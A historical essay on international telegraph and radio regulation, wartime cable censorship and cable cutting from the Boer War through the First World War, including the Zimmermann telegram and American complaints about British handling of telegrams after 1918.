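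The protection was an exemption from Article 3, which required coast stations and ships to exchange messages whatever equipment they used. A separate protocol let a government exempt certain coast stations if others in the same region provided an adequate open service, and the government itself decided how many and which ones. The US Navy Bureau of Equipment's *International Wireless Telegraph Convention* (1907) lists 18 countries that gave up this option at once. France, which had supported regulation in 1903, was among the nine that did not.

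The convention allowed a system that could not communicate with others only if the cause was the system's specific nature, and not devices added solely to prevent communication. Members could also put pressure on non-member countries, because members' coast stations could refuse to transmit messages to those countries' ships.

Delegates fought harder over messages between ships. *Ambassador Tower to the Secretary of State* (Tower, 1906) reports that the United States at first stood alone in demanding that ships be required to connect with each other, and that Britain's chief delegate promised to fight this "tooth and nail". Britain then offered to accept the requirement for messages about saving life and property, but the Americans refused to compromise and won the vote. Tower was an American delegate and had reason to dwell on his side's success, but the treaty supports the outline of his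 account. The rule went into a supplementary agreement, which 21 countries signed. Britain and Italy did not sign it, so they could join the main convention without breaking their contracts with Marconi.

The London convention of July 1912 removed most of these concessions.

| Question | Berlin, 1906 | London, 1912 |
|---|---|---|
| Must ships and coast stations connect whatever their equipment? | Yes | Yes |
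| Could a government exempt some coast stations? | Yes, if others nearby provided an open service | No such clause |
| Must ships connect with each other? | Only under the supplementary agreement | Yes, in the main convention |
| Must fixed stations on land connect with each other? | Not covered | They could not refuse because of the other station's equipment, but each country decided which messages its stations carried |

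Italy took longest to free itself from its contract with Marconi. In 1905 he offered to cancel it, but Italy declined because it would have lost free use of his patents. Italy signed the 1906 treaty on the condition that it could not ratify until the contract expired or Marconi agreed to change it. He relaxed the terms in February 1911, which allowed Italy to ratify and take part in the London conference.

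The Berlin convention came into force in July 1908, about six years after the incident with the emperor's brother. The company's own journal, the Marconi Review (1928), called the end of non-intercommunication perhaps the most striking decision made at Berlin.

The radio conventions gave each country one vote but let governments claim extra votes for their colonies, up to a total of six. Under the 1912 list, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and the United States each had six votes.

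### Why governments kept the power to cut off

Exchanging telegrams benefited both sides every day, and a state that refused its neighbours' messages could expect the same treatment in return. But governments expected to need the power to cut off service in war or revolt, when they would trust one another least. A promise never to use it would have obliged a government to let an enemy's agents send telegrams from its own offices. The union could not have enforced such a promise, because its central office collected information, published tariffs and prepared proposed changes but could not punish a member.

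Governments could have accepted smaller limits on their right to suspend service, such as advance notice or a guarantee for messages in transit. They had already agreed to let coded telegrams cross their territory in normal times. But Article 8 treated a country's own messages and those in transit alike. Every member had the same right to suspend service, although the effects were very unequal. If Switzerland suspended service, a telegram from Berlin to Rome could go through Austria. If Britain suspended it at a relay station on a route to Africa or Asia, the sender might have no good alternative, and a small country that did the same in return would do Britain little harm.

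Marconi's company was easier to restrain because it operated under national law. It needed permission to run coast stations in many countries, and it needed their land telegraphs to deliver its messages. The 1906 convention told each government to impose the rules on private stations and on ships flying its flag. Germany, France and the United States also had rival equipment, so the company could not resist by withholding its own. Britain's interests differed from the company's, and once Britain had its exemptions, it accepted a rule that the company had opposed. Governments had less power over the company if they had given up their freedom by contract, as Italy had done in exchange for patents. Italy needed the company's consent to recover that freedom.

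Both radio conventions barred coast stations from turning away a ship because of its equipment, which ended Marconi's practice of doing so. Governments exempted their own naval and military stations from this rule, although these still had to answer distress calls and avoid interference as far as possible. Article 17 of both conventions also extended Articles 7 and 8 of the St Petersburg convention to radio, so a government could still order a coast station to stop a message or suspend its service.

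## British censorship in the Boer War and the French and German cables

Britain used Article 8 in October 1899, when it went to war with the Transvaal and the Orange Free State, two Boer republics in southern Africa. It stopped coded telegrams and censored the rest across much of southern and eastern Africa, including French, German and Portuguese colonies that depended on the same cables. France and Germany already had some ocean cables, and both built more over the next decade.

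### How the censorship worked

Two cable routes linked Europe with southern Africa. One ran through the Mediterranean and the Red Sea to Aden and then down the east coast, and the other ran down the west coast to Cape Town. Britain ruled both Aden and Cape Town, so British censors there could read almost everything that passed.

Hansard (1900), the record of debates in Parliament, contains the fullest official description of the censorship. On 2 February 1900 Robert Hanbury, a Treasury minister, said that Britain had issued notices under Article 8 suspending telegrams in code or cipher to and from 14 territories. All other telegrams to and from these territories had to pass a censor at Aden or Cape Town.

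| Ruled by | Territories on the list |
|---|---|
| Britain | Cape Colony, Natal, Rhodesia, British Central Africa, British East Africa, Zanzibar, Mauritius, Seychelles |
| Boer governments | Transvaal, Orange Free State |
| Portugal | Mozambique, Delagoa Bay |
| Germany | German East Africa |
| France | Madagascar |

Delagoa Bay mattered most to the army because its port, Lourenço Marques, had a railway to the Transvaal. A merchant there could pass a coded telegram to the Boers within a day or so. German East Africa and Madagascar were far from the fighting, but someone there could have forwarded a message to Delagoa Bay, which is presumably why Britain included them. Without the Article 8 notice, Britain would have had to let through a coded telegram from Berlin to a German colony.

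Hansard records that in March 1900 a War Office spokesman told the Commons that specially appointed military officers did the censoring, but would not name them or explain how they worked. In Cape Colony, telegraph clerks refused any private or press message about troop movements, transport or defences unless an officer had countersigned it, according to *The Telegraph Censorship* (1899) in New Zealand's Wanganui Chronicle.

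By late March 1900, Britain had relaxed its ban and allowed coded messages to foreign territories, including Lourenço Marques, but not yet to its own colonies in South Africa. Hansard records that the MP Edward Sassoon complained of the discontent this caused in the colonies. The government replied that the commander in South Africa had recommended the distinction on military grounds.

By May 1901 the army also accepted some commercial codes. Major J. M. Walter, the acting censor at army headquarters, issued *Rules for the Guidance of Press Censors in South Africa* (1901), which listed 14 published code books that senders could use in overseas telegrams. Censors could look up the words in a published book but could not read a firm's private code. Senders were supposed to attach a translation, and a censor could demand to see their code book. Six banking businesses could use private code words,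 but only to give a sum of money, identify the sending office or prove that a message was genuine. Foreign consuls could write to each other and to their governments in cipher. Everyone else had to write in plain English, French, German, Italian, Dutch, Portuguese, Spanish or Latin, and a censor without an interpreter could refuse any of these except English.

### Complaints and documented harm

British merchants made some of the clearest complaints. In June 1902, two weeks after the war ended, John Leng, the member for Dundee, told the Commons that the continuing ban on private codes was causing merchants inconvenience and expense, as Hansard records. Without codes, they had to pay for more words. Foreign firms had the same problem until Britain relaxed the rules, but they complained to their own governments and newspapers.

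The censors also stopped political messages. On 14 February 1900 the chairman of the South Africa Conciliation Committee cabled a Cape Town newspaper the text of a resolution that a Liberal conference in London had passed. A censor at Cape Town stopped the cable, and the sender heard nothing for more than two weeks. When David Lloyd George asked why, a minister replied that the military authorities had full discretion, according to Hansard.

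Evidence of harm to foreign governments is thinner. In mid-November 1899 a press cable from London, printed in the Marlborough Express' *The Cable Service*, reported that censors at Cape Town were examining all official telegrams, even those in code, except Portugal's messages to Delagoa Bay. French newspapers took offence and called Portugal Britain's "accomplice". The telegraph union's journal, the Journal télégraphique (1900), wrote in January that the restrictions had caused some difficulty for trade and "apparently" for official messages between European states and their distant colonies. The journal had to serve Britain as well as its critics, and it called the censorship entirely legitimate, so its admission of some harm is more convincing than an angry newspaper article.

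A broken cable also caused some of the delays. The Marlborough Express also reported that the cable between Mozambique and Delagoa Bay was out of order from late October until mid-November, which overloaded the west coast route. A merchant in Hamburg waiting for a reply in those weeks could not have known whether a censor or the broken cable was delaying it.

Many foreigners also suspected that Britain was profiting from what its censors read. Ahvenainen writes that the censorship gave the British advance knowledge and made the other great powers consider what lessons to draw from it. The censors had the opportunity, since they read every plain-language telegram. But a merchant who lost a sale could rarely prove that a censor had leaked the price, so commercial spying is much harder to document than delays.

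German politicians objected to British interference with letters too. On 13 February 1902 the Reichstag, the German parliament, debated British violations of the secrecy of mail passing through Cape Town, according to the index entry *Burenkrieg* in the Reichstagsprotokolle. The politicians had some grounds for complaint, because the army's rules normally allowed censors to let letters to and from the United Kingdom and overseas colonies through unopened, but had no such general exemption for letters to and from continental Europe.

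Newspapers in Germany, France, Italy and Russia proposed either making all submarine cables permanently neutral or building rival lines at once. The Journal télégraphique thought neutrality was impossible because the 1884 cable convention left belligerents free to act, and Britain had declared that in wartime it would treat cables as if the convention did not exist. Several states had joined only on that condition. The journal concluded that the only solution was to lay cables that landed outside British territory, but warned that these would need enough traffic to avoid becoming a heavy burden on governments.

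### Fashoda and French cable policy

France had experienced a similar problem in 1898. That September a British-led force under Herbert Kitchener reached Fashoda, on the upper Nile, and found a small French expedition under Captain Jean-Baptiste Marchand already there. Both countries wanted the territory. Kitchener could report to London over the telegraph line through Egypt, but Marchand had no line of his own. The French foreign minister, Théophile Delcassé, therefore first heard of the meeting from the British, who passed on Kitchener's claim that Marchand's party was short of supplies and in danger. Delcassé also needed British help to send Marchand a message. Marchand's own report reached Paris only in late October, with an officer who had travelled down the Nile. France withdrew soon afterwards.

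The French government was at a disadvantage while it negotiated without its own officer's account, but Britain's far larger force at Fashoda and stronger navy probably mattered more to the outcome. A French submarine cable would not have solved the communication problem, because Fashoda was deep inside Africa and the missing link was on land.

By the start of 1900, a French company had already laid about 3,800 miles of cable from Brest to Cape Cod, and France owned four of the world's 43 cable ships. France then concentrated on links to its colonies, with a cable from Indochina to the Chinese port of Amoy in 1901 and one from Brest to Dakar, in Senegal, in 1905.

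In November 1901 the French government also bought a British company, the South American Cable Company, to gain control of its concession between Africa and Brazil, according to History of the Atlantic Cable & Undersea Communications' *German Cable Companies*. Although France resented its own dependence on British cables, it used the concession to obstruct Germany's planned cable from Liberia to Brazil until 1910, when France gave up its monopoly.

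### Germany's Atlantic cables

At the beginning of 1899 Germany had no factory for making ocean cables, no ship for laying them and only one long cable, which ran about 1,300 miles from Emden to Vigo in Spain. Felten and Guilleaume, the German manufacturer, had founded a company in 1896 to lay a cable to New York so that Germany would no longer need foreign lines. A British firm, the Telegraph Construction and Maintenance Company, made the cable and laid it as far as Vigo, but the scheme went no further. Shareholders received an average dividend of 3 percent over the line's first eight years, which gave investors little reason to extend it across the Atlantic without public help.

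The help came in 1899. According to an entry in a German company handbook, *Deutsch-Atlantische Telegraphen-Gesellschaft in Cöln*, the German Atlantic Telegraph Company was founded in Cologne that February to create an independent connection between Germany and the United States. On 27 May the American president gave it permission to land a cable, and on 28 May the German government granted the concession to Felten and Guilleaume, which later transferred it to the new company.

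The German government agreed to pay 1.4 million marks a year for 40 years. In return it kept the cable charges on telegrams between Germany and North America, and the countries beyond them, up to 1.7 million marks a year. If charges rose above that, it received 25 centimes per word on the extra traffic. The state therefore bore the risk of poor business in the early years but could profit if telegrams brought in more than 1.4 million marks. The post office operated the German end of the cable, and the company needed its approval before signing a contract with a foreign government.

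The cable still needed a relay station on the way. Portugal allowed one in the Azores but charged a transit fee of 5 centimes a word on most of the traffic and required the company to connect other islands in the group. The company eventually did this by radio in 1909.

The cable from Emden to New York opened on 28 August 1900. A British firm, the Telegraph Construction and Maintenance Company, manufactured it, although Felten and Guilleaume supplied the core and armouring. British ships laid it. In New York it came ashore at a station owned by Commercial Cable, an American firm associated with the German company.

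Germany was meanwhile building its own cable industry. On 27 May 1899 Felten and Guilleaume and the German Atlantic company set up Norddeutsche Seekabelwerke to take over a cable factory planned for Nordenham, on the river Weser. The Journal télégraphique reported that the site covered 16 hectares and that the finished factory would be able to make a transatlantic cable in about 100 days. The new company's first cable ship, the Von Podbielski, came from a Scottish shipyard, but the larger Stephan, launched soon afterwards, was built in Stettin. Nordenham made the whole of the next Atlantic cable, so Germany had replaced its British supplier on this route in about four years. The Stephan laid the cable in 1903 and 1904 with help from the Von Podbielski. The cable cost 20.1 million marks and had a thicker core for faster signalling.

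The table shows the main long-distance German cables before the First World War. Some lengths come from an official German list, *Die seit dem Jahre 1901 neugeschaffenen wichtigeren Kabelverbindungen*, and the length of the 1900 cable is from *Submarine Telegraphs*, an American account from the early 1900s.

| Opened | Route | Miles | Main manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1896 | Emden–Vigo | 1,300 | British |
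| 1900 | Emden–Azores–New York | 4,800 | British |
| 1904 | Emden–Azores–New York | 4,900 | German |
| 1905 | Dutch East Indies–Yap–Guam, and Yap–Shanghai | 3,900 | German |
| 1909–1911 | Emden–Tenerife–Liberia–Brazil | 5,750 ordered | German |

### The Dutch partnership in East Asia

The Netherlands depended on the Eastern group's cables through India to reach the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia. Ahvenainen argues that a second route across the Atlantic, America and the Pacific made no economic sense because it was longer and more expensive. But the Dutch foreign minister, Melvil van Lynden, told parliament in 1902 that since the Netherlands had to rely on foreign cables, it was safer to use the lines of several countries in case one was cut in wartime.

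On 24 July 1901 the German and Dutch governments agreed to subsidize a cable company for 40 years. Its cables would connect the Dutch East Indies and German territory in China with the planned American Pacific cable. Germany would pay 1,025,000 marks a year and the Netherlands 375,000. The Dutch got a second route for about a quarter of the subsidy, and Germany got access to an island group where it needed landing rights.

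The new lines met on Yap, a German island in the western Pacific. One ran south to Menado in the Dutch East Indies, another east to Guam, where it joined the American cable, and a third northwest to Shanghai. Eastern's Asian company urged the United States to refuse the landing at Guam, but the Americans allowed it in October 1903, on condition that the German-Dutch company had no exclusive rights and joined no tariff agreements. The line through Guam opened in April 1905 and the one to Shanghai in October.

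These cables were less independent than they appeared. The company agreed on traffic and tariffs with Eastern and Great Northern before it applied to land a cable in China. The Eastern group also secretly owned half of the American Pacific cable. In 1909 the German writer Hermann Thurn still believed that the American cable had ended British domination of the cable business.

### Did the censorship cause the building?

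The Boer War cannot have caused the 1900 cable. Felten and Guilleaume had planned a line to New York in 1896, and Germany had granted the concession by the end of May 1899, more than four months before the censorship began. By then the companies that would run the cable and the Nordenham factory both existed, although the factory was not yet finished. Germany also built first to New York, while the censors worked on the routes to southern and eastern Africa. German East Africa, the only German colony on Britain's list, still had no German cable to Europe in 1914.

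Commercial motives explain more of Germany's cable building. The German post office expected to earn money from American telegrams, and Felten and Guilleaume wanted orders for cable. *Funkentelegrafie und deutsche Kolonien* (Friedewald, 2001), a lecture on German colonial radio, attributes the cable building to a desire to escape both British control and the tariffs that British companies dictated.

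Concerns about influence and prestige also predate the war. A German colonial newspaper was discussing the need for independent cables by 1897. At the turn of the century, the German Foreign Ministry worried that Reuters, the British news agency, used British cables to spread pro-British news and belittled or misrepresented events in Germany. The ministry wanted German news agencies to reach the Far East over cables that Britain did not control.

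The censorship probably had more influence on what came later. In January 1900, the Journal télégraphique attributed the press campaign for new cables to it. Ahvenainen finds that it had made the Dutch uneasy, and they signed their agreement with Germany during the war. The evidence for the Dutch case is mixed, however, because van Lynden's public argument was about cut cables, not censors, and Germany's offer to pay most of the cost was also attractive. The war gave supporters of independent cables a recent example to cite when asking parliaments for money. It may have sped up the later lines or made them easier to finance, but Germany would almost certainly have had its own Atlantic cable without it.

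### War and peacetime value

Headrick calls the French and German networks "a hopeless endeavor" because they cost too much and British ships could cut them in wartime. Friedewald describes Germany's own cables as a solution only for peacetime. Both are right about a war between Germany and Britain, and Britain cut German cables in August 1914.

Germany was neutral in the Boer War, when its newspapers complained about the British censors. Britain could read and stop German telegrams because they passed through its territory. It could have stopped messages on a German cable from Emden to the Azores and New York only by cutting the line at sea, which would have been an attack on a neutral country's property. The German cables therefore gave some protection when Britain was at war with a country other than Germany, but only for telegrams to places the cables reached, which did not include German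 East Africa.

Germany's payments under the 1899 contract and the Dutch agreement came to about 2.4 million marks a year, or nearly $580,000, slightly less than Britain's subsidies to its private cable companies, which had averaged a little over $600,000 a year between 1880 and 1902. Unlike an ordinary subsidy, the payment for the 1900 cable also brought in revenue from telegrams.

Germany had almost no ocean cables of its own in 1895, but Friedewald writes that it soon became the fourth-largest cable power. Telegrams to Togo and Cameroon became considerably cheaper when a branch from the South American line connected the colonies in January 1913. The factory at Nordenham also found foreign customers, and in 1907 it made 904 nautical miles of cable to link Denmark and Russia for Great Northern, Eastern's Danish partner.

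## Cutting and reading cables in war, 1898–1918

The United States cut telegraph cables during its war with Spain in 1898, sixteen years before Britain cut Germany's. The British Colonial Office studied the American example in a confidential 1900 memorandum, now in the Public Record Office, because it wanted legal advice on whether Britain, when neutral, should censor the telegrams of countries at war.

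### Cable cutting in the Spanish-American War

The memorandum grouped cables by who ruled the land at each end.

| Ends of the cable | What American forces cut |
|---|---|
| Both in enemy territory | Santiago–Manzanillo in Cuba; Manila–Iloilo in the Philippines |
| One in enemy territory, one in neutral territory | Manila–Hong Kong; Santiago–Haiti; an apparently abandoned cable from Santiago to Jamaica |
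| Both in neutral territory | None |

The Americans seem to have made all these cuts in Spanish territorial waters. General Greely, the US Army's Chief Signal Officer, had decided beforehand that an attacker could destroy even a neutral company's cable, but only within the enemy's territorial jurisdiction. This limit made cable cutting more dangerous, because Spanish forts could fire on boats close to the Cuban shore, and the Americans sometimes suffered heavy losses. Spain talked of isolating the United States by cutting every Atlantic cable, which would have included lines between two neutral countries, but it never seriously tried.

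The United Nations' *Eastern Extension, Australasia and China Telegraph Company, Ltd* (1923) reprints an arbitration award that describes the cutting of the Manila cable. On 1 May 1898 Commodore George Dewey defeated the Spanish squadron in Manila Bay and proposed that both sides use the cable to Hong Kong. The Spanish captain-general refused, and Dewey cut it the next morning. The Eastern group's Asian company, which owned the cable, then obeyed a Spanish order to seal the Hong Kong end, although Hong Kong was British. Dewey therefore could not use the line and had to send his reports to Hong Kong by ship.

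On 12 May Greely ordered cable companies not to transmit messages useful to Spain. The order was ambiguous, and British and French companies decided that it covered only land lines in the United States and the short cables that landed there. They kept carrying Spanish government telegrams across the Atlantic through Canada, Newfoundland and the French island of St Pierre. The two American companies refused such telegrams, so Spain's business moved to the British ones. The American government accepted the British and French companies' interpretation and did not seize their property to force them to comply.

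The United States also benefited from open neutral cables. According to the Public Record Office memorandum, the Spanish commander in Cuba telegraphed Madrid daily through Jamaica and Bermuda in early May, while American cruisers reported from Kingston. Neither side protested to Britain. The memorandum concluded that Britain, with its worldwide trade and powerful navy, probably gained most from keeping cables on neutral territory free.

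Companies that lost cables had little success in claiming compensation. The American Attorney-General reportedly rejected the British claims, arguing that the right to destroy property in enemy territory extended to neutral property. Britain took the Manila cables case to arbitration, seeking £912 for repairs, and lost in November 1923. The tribunal found that the company's Spanish concession had made it in effect a Spanish public service, as its obedience to Spain at Hong Kong confirmed. A French company did receive compensation for its cables between Cuba and Haiti, but it had repaired them quickly at American request, and American commanders had used them to reach President McKinley. Neutral ownership therefore gave a company little protection if a country at war controlled its landing rights.

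The government's lawyers answered the memorandum in August 1900. In *International Telegraphs in Time of War*, Finlay and Carson (1900) advised that there were some cables a belligerent should not ordinarily cut. But they did not rule out cutting even these on the high seas, since one of them might be an essential link.

### The *Alert* and the German cables

An article from the U.S. Department of Defense, citing the writer John Bulloch, dates the British plan to 1912. That year the Committee of Imperial Defence decided that one of Britain's first operations in a war with Germany must be to stop the Germans from using their international cables. The government issued a secret standing order to do so.

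Britain declared war at 11 p.m. on 4 August 1914. A few hours later the Post Office cable ship *Alert* left Dover without a naval escort, because the navy could not spare one. Only Superintendent Bourdeaux, who was in charge of the operation, knew its purpose when the ship sailed. The crew dragged the seabed with grapnels and cut four cables overnight, starting with the one to Spain. The fifth was harder to lift in worsening weather, and they cut it just as unidentified destroyers arrived. These were French, and their crews cheered when they learned what the *Alert* was doing.

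Accounts of the operation differ on several points:

- **The ship.** The Department of Defense article names the *Telconia*, another cable ship, and puts it off Emden, which is on the North Sea and far from the Channel. Encyclopedia Britannica's *Submarine Cable Telegraphy*, written in the early 1920s, credits a British cruiser. Later archival research identified the *Alert*.
- **The date.** Offensive Cyber Working Group's *CS Alert* (2021) gives 5 August, and a headline in that afternoon's Asheville Gazette-News (1914), an American newspaper, already reported the German cable cut. The encyclopedia's claim that Germany lost its direct connection within four hours of the declaration is probably a little too early.
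- **The number.** Some accounts mention two cables and others five. The two were the lines from Emden to New York through the Azores, and the five included cables to France and Spain.

Germany may also have kept an indirect route for a few months. Evans (2010), in *The Path to Freedom*, writes that Britain made Portugal close Germany's last cable connection to America, through the Azores, in December 1914. This is compatible with the Channel cuts. The western halves of both New York cables stayed in place until British ships cut them in March 1917, so a message that reached the Azores another way could still have gone on to New York.

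Britain and France later reused much of the German cable. Between July 1915 and February 1916 the British ship *Dacia* lifted nearly 450 nautical miles of the German line to Tenerife and relaid it as part of a link between Brest and Casablanca. By July 1917 one of the German cables to New York ran from Cornwall to Halifax, Canada, under British control.

Britain also put censors in cable stations across the empire. GoCertify's *War and 'Censorship'*, a popular account on a computing trade website, gives a total of about 580 censors and 50,000 messages a day. These figures are plausible, at roughly 86 messages per censor, but need a better source. The Marconi company let censors monitor its long-distance radio stations, and Bruton writes that suspicious messages went to Room 40, the Admiralty's codebreaking section.

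### How cutting cables helped Britain read messages

After August 1914 German officials had four main ways to reach the Americas.

| Route | How it worked | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Radio | A station at Nauen, near Berlin, sent Morse code to Sayville, New York | Britain could listen, and the US Navy supervised Sayville |
| Swedish diplomatic telegrams | Swedish officials forwarded German messages through Stockholm and Buenos Aires | British codebreakers learned to recognize them |
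| American diplomatic cable | American officials forwarded coded German messages from Berlin to Washington | The line passed through Britain |
| Cargo submarine | The *Deutschland* carried documents across the Atlantic | It was far too slow for urgent messages |

The American cryptologist William Friedman explained in a lecture, published by the NSA, how the Swedish route failed. Germany disguised one of its codes before giving messages to the Swedes, but the disguised code still bore some resemblance to the original. This made the British suspicious, and once they understood the method, the disguise gave no protection.

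Cutting an enemy's cables usually makes its messages harder to intercept, because they move to other routes. But Britain could also listen to most of Germany's other routes, so interception became easier. Some later accounts treat easier interception as the purpose of the cutting. The 1912 decision, as the Department of Defense article describes it, was only about stopping Germany from using the cables, so the gain in intelligence may have been partly luck.

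German officials overestimated the security of radio. Room 40 had German naval code books and was decoding messages that the German government thought secure (Tworek 2016, *How Not to Build a World Wireless Network*).

### The Zimmermann telegram

In January 1917 Arthur Zimmermann, the German foreign minister, sent a coded telegram to the German minister in Mexico. If the United States entered the war, Germany wanted an alliance with Mexico and would support its recovery of Texas, New Mexico and Arizona.

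The American government had let Germany use the American diplomatic cable because it hoped this would help peace efforts. American officials forwarded the telegram from Berlin to Washington without knowing what it meant. British intelligence copied it at a relay station near Land's End, in Cornwall. Johann von Bernstorff, the German ambassador in Washington, then sent the message on to Mexico by commercial telegraph on 19 January.

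Germany had used a fairly new code, 0075, for the first stage, and Room 40 could only partly read it. The legation in Mexico did not have the code book for 0075, so Bernstorff's staff had to re-encode the message in an older code, 13040, which Room 40 had broken in 1915. In these codes, groups of figures stood for words and names. Walter Page, the American ambassador in London, explained in a telegram reproduced by DocsTeach that 97556 represented Zimmermann's signature and that the second group, 13042, identified the code.

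Britain wanted to show the telegram to the United States without revealing that it was reading American diplomatic traffic. Captain Reginald Hall, the director of naval intelligence, feared the Americans would change their codes if they found out, according to a book review in The Washington Times (2012). A British agent therefore bribed a telegraph employee in Mexico for a copy of Bernstorff's version. Britain could then say it had obtained the message there and would expose only its knowledge of the older code.

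Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-Gram 001* distinguishes what happened from the public story, which was that an agent had stolen an uncoded copy in Mexico. Britain gave American officials details of the older code so that they could find Bernstorff's telegram in the company's records and check the text themselves. When Page sent the British text to President Wilson on 24 February, he had suggested looking for the telegram at the cable office in Washington.

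American newspapers published the story on 1 March. Some readers suspected a forgery until Zimmermann admitted on 3 March that he had written it. Congress declared war on 6 April.

If Germany had still had its own cable to New York, it could have sent the telegram to Washington without crossing British territory. But Bernstorff would still have had to forward it to Mexico, where a British agent could have bought a copy. Cutting the cables made the telegram much easier to intercept, and the copy from Cornwall told Hall what to look for.

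### German attacks on Allied cables

German ships raided two isolated British stations in 1914. In September a landing party cut the Pacific cable at Fanning Island. In November the cruiser *Emden* attacked the station in the Cocos Islands, in the Indian Ocean. The staff sent an alarm that brought an Australian warship, which battered the *Emden* until its captain ran it aground. The Germans cut a dummy cable that the staff had laid out. Encyclopedia Britannica records that they damaged real cables as well, while Bruton writes that the dummy allowed service to continue. Both agree that the raid did little lasting harm.

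Submarines did more damage. According to Tworek, they began cutting cables in May 1915 and by April 1917 had severed all of Britain's outgoing cables except the Atlantic ones. At one break, a Norwegian repair crew found a capsule containing a rheostat, an adjustable resistor. Engineers located breaks by measuring resistance, so the rheostat would have made the break seem further away than it was. The capsule also held a note that read "No more Reuter war-lies on this line".

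The encyclopedia, by contrast, lists only the Fanning and Cocos raids as enemy interference and attributes other failures to wear and missed repairs. It may have left out attacks that were still secret. The two accounts are easier to reconcile if British ships repaired most of the damage. According to Rielage's (2009) review of Jonathan Winkler's book *Nexus*, British naval superiority made quick repairs possible, and Britain remained the hub of what was left of the international network.

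The Atlantic cables were in poor condition in early 1917. A British Post Office study of 7 February, described in War on the Rocks' *Trans-Atlantic Bandwidth*, counted 17 cables between Europe and North America. Seven were out of service and three more were faulty. The rest could carry about 1.2 million words a week in each direction, and other users had already claimed much of that. When Britain shared the study in April, American officials were dismayed because they would need the cables to communicate with an army in France.

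In mid-February 1917 a German submarine cut several lines linking Britain with Portugal, Gibraltar and the Azores. From January to September 1918 Germany ran a larger campaign, using submarines with special grapnels and cutting gear. According to Winkler, the submarines never cut enough cables in a short time to have a strategic effect, but they made the shortage worse and kept the Allies on the defensive. Britain had many routes and repair ships, so to have a strategic effect Germany would have had to cut cables faster than Britain could mend them.

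### The effect on neutral trade and news

Neutral merchants lost cable routes and the privacy of their messages. In 1913 the two German cables to New York carried 826,000 messages and accounted for 32 percent of the traffic of Commercial Cable, the American firm that worked with them. After August 1914 that traffic had to use other cables, most of which were subject to British censorship.

Britain also banned most private commercial codes. The encyclopedia gives the example of a firm that had sent about 40 coded telegrams a week for £1 each. In plain English, they would have cost about £320 a week, eight times as much. Messages on important lines were often delayed by several days and sometimes by weeks, although heavy government traffic and damaged cables caused part of the delay.

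Censorship also supported the naval blockade. A telegram ordering copper for a Dutch port, for example, might reveal that the real buyer was German. Rielage reports Winkler's finding that Britain's control of information grew into a coordinated effort that reinforced its naval and economic blockades. It is hard to say how much trade this stopped, because officials could also learn about cargoes from ships' papers and informants.

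Neutral governments censored telegrams too, and this took a great deal of labour even when the government owned the network. Andreas Marklund's article, published alongside Bruton's, describes how Denmark began on 1 August 1914 by forbidding false or sensational messages about Danish conditions. The system worked badly. The state telegraph transmitted about 7,000 telegrams a day, but its staff gave the foreign ministry's censors only 500 to 600 of them. In June 1918 the ministry hired ten women with good language skills to sort the rest, partly because it could pay them less than men.

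Germany's main answer to British control of news was Transocean, a state-supported agency that sent reports by radio from Nauen to Sayville. The reports then went by telegraph to the American news agencies and by October 1916 reached about 2,000 American newspapers. The New York Herald had refused in September 1914 to print messages from Sayville, calling them inventions. A year later it was publishing some because they contained news that British censors had blocked. Bernstorff concluded that radio had weakened British censorship, since American correspondents in Berlin could now send reports almost without restriction.

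The service still had little influence. Evans, who later published as Tworek, finds that at least a tenth of the transmissions never arrived and that others came too late for the day's papers. American readers complained of propaganda, while readers in East Asia, who received the same reports through the United States, found them too American. One trivial item announced that a Berlin railway station had a waiting room for the nobility but no smoking room. Winkler judged the German radio networks "ambitious, but ultimately unsuccessful", and Tworek (2014) agrees in *Wireless Telegraphy* that they did little to change neutral opinion. Poor reporting was a large part of the problem, so the failure is only weak evidence of how effective British censorship was.

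Radio also left Germany dependent on other countries. The US Navy supervised the station at Sayville, and American marines seized it as soon as the United States entered the war. Allied forces had captured or destroyed German stations in the Pacific within months of the war's start, and those in South West Africa by early 1915.

In mid-1916 German officials began planning a world radio network to bypass British cables. They wanted stations in neutral countries, where British forces could not lawfully destroy them. The government secretly agreed to pay the expenses of Telefunken, the German radio company, in places such as Mexico, China and Java. The Dutch were willing to help in Java, but the stations there never communicated properly with the German station at Nauen before the war ended. In China, Telefunken worked through a Danish engineer, Sophus Larsen, who signed a contract for three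 stations in November 1917. Chinese officials suspected German backing and demanded proof that he had £500,000. The German effort failed partly because Larsen could not write to Berlin safely, since letters and telegrams crossed enemy territory. He finally transferred the contract to a Japanese firm to keep it from Marconi.

### How much cable control affected the outcome

The Zimmermann telegram made it easier for the United States to enter the war and may have brought the decision forward, but the country would probably have entered anyway if German submarines had gone on sinking its ships. The British government's history blog, in *The Zimmermann Telegram and Room 40* (2017), describes a public outcry, but also notes that the United States had broken off relations with Germany on 3 February over unrestricted submarine warfare. The break came three weeks before Wilson saw the telegram.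 Friedman's lecture ties the telegram's influence to the date of American entry. This is more modest and more convincing than the largest claim made for cable control, which is that the telegram brought the United States into the war. Even a few months' delay in American entry could have mattered to the Allies, though nobody can say how long the delay would have been without the telegram.

Room 40's naval intelligence is weaker evidence for the value of cutting cables. German warships at sea had to use radio even with the cables intact, so Britain would still have read many of their messages. Cutting the cables mainly affected diplomatic, commercial and press messages, which Germany could otherwise have sent over its own lines.

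Britain's continued use of its own network probably mattered more than Germany's loss of its cables. Encyclopedia Britannica argued that without telegraphs to the Dominions, the self-governing parts of the empire, arranging for their troops to help Britain would have taken months. That is plausible for the first weeks of the war, but the account was written from a British point of view soon after victory. Germany fought for more than four years without its ocean cables, but most of its fighting was in Europe, where it could still direct its armies by land line.

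## American resistance, radio and the end of British dominance, 1919–1929

At the end of the First World War, the United States still depended on cables that Britain could monitor or close. According to *Issues in British and American Signals Intelligence, 1919-1932* (Ferris, 2015), when the United States joined the war, it left the censorship of ocean cables to Britain and France. In 1919 only one cable, a French line from Cape Cod, ran from the United States to the European mainland without touching British territory or the Azores. Over the next three years American officials tried to reduce this dependence through international rules, control of landing rights and a new radio company.

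### Complaints about British handling of telegrams

British censorship continued for some time after the armistice of November 1918. American firms complained that the censors delayed their telegrams and gave the contents to British competitors. In a letter to President Wilson in July 1920, Secretary of State Bainbridge Colby made a similar charge about the British company that served Brazil. *Colonia vs the U.S. Navy*, an article by the British telegraph museum PK Porthcurno, quotes the letter. In December the State Department sent Britain a list of 56 complaints.

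In *The British Ambassador (Geddes) to the Secretary of State*, Geddes denied that British firms had seen anything the censors learned. He blamed the delays on disorganized telegraphs in Europe and crowded Atlantic cables, and pointed out that two American companies owned or leased every cable between Britain and the United States. Britain could trace only eleven of the telegrams, all from the American military mission in Berlin. On average, the British Post Office had passed them to the American companies' London offices within 40 minutes.

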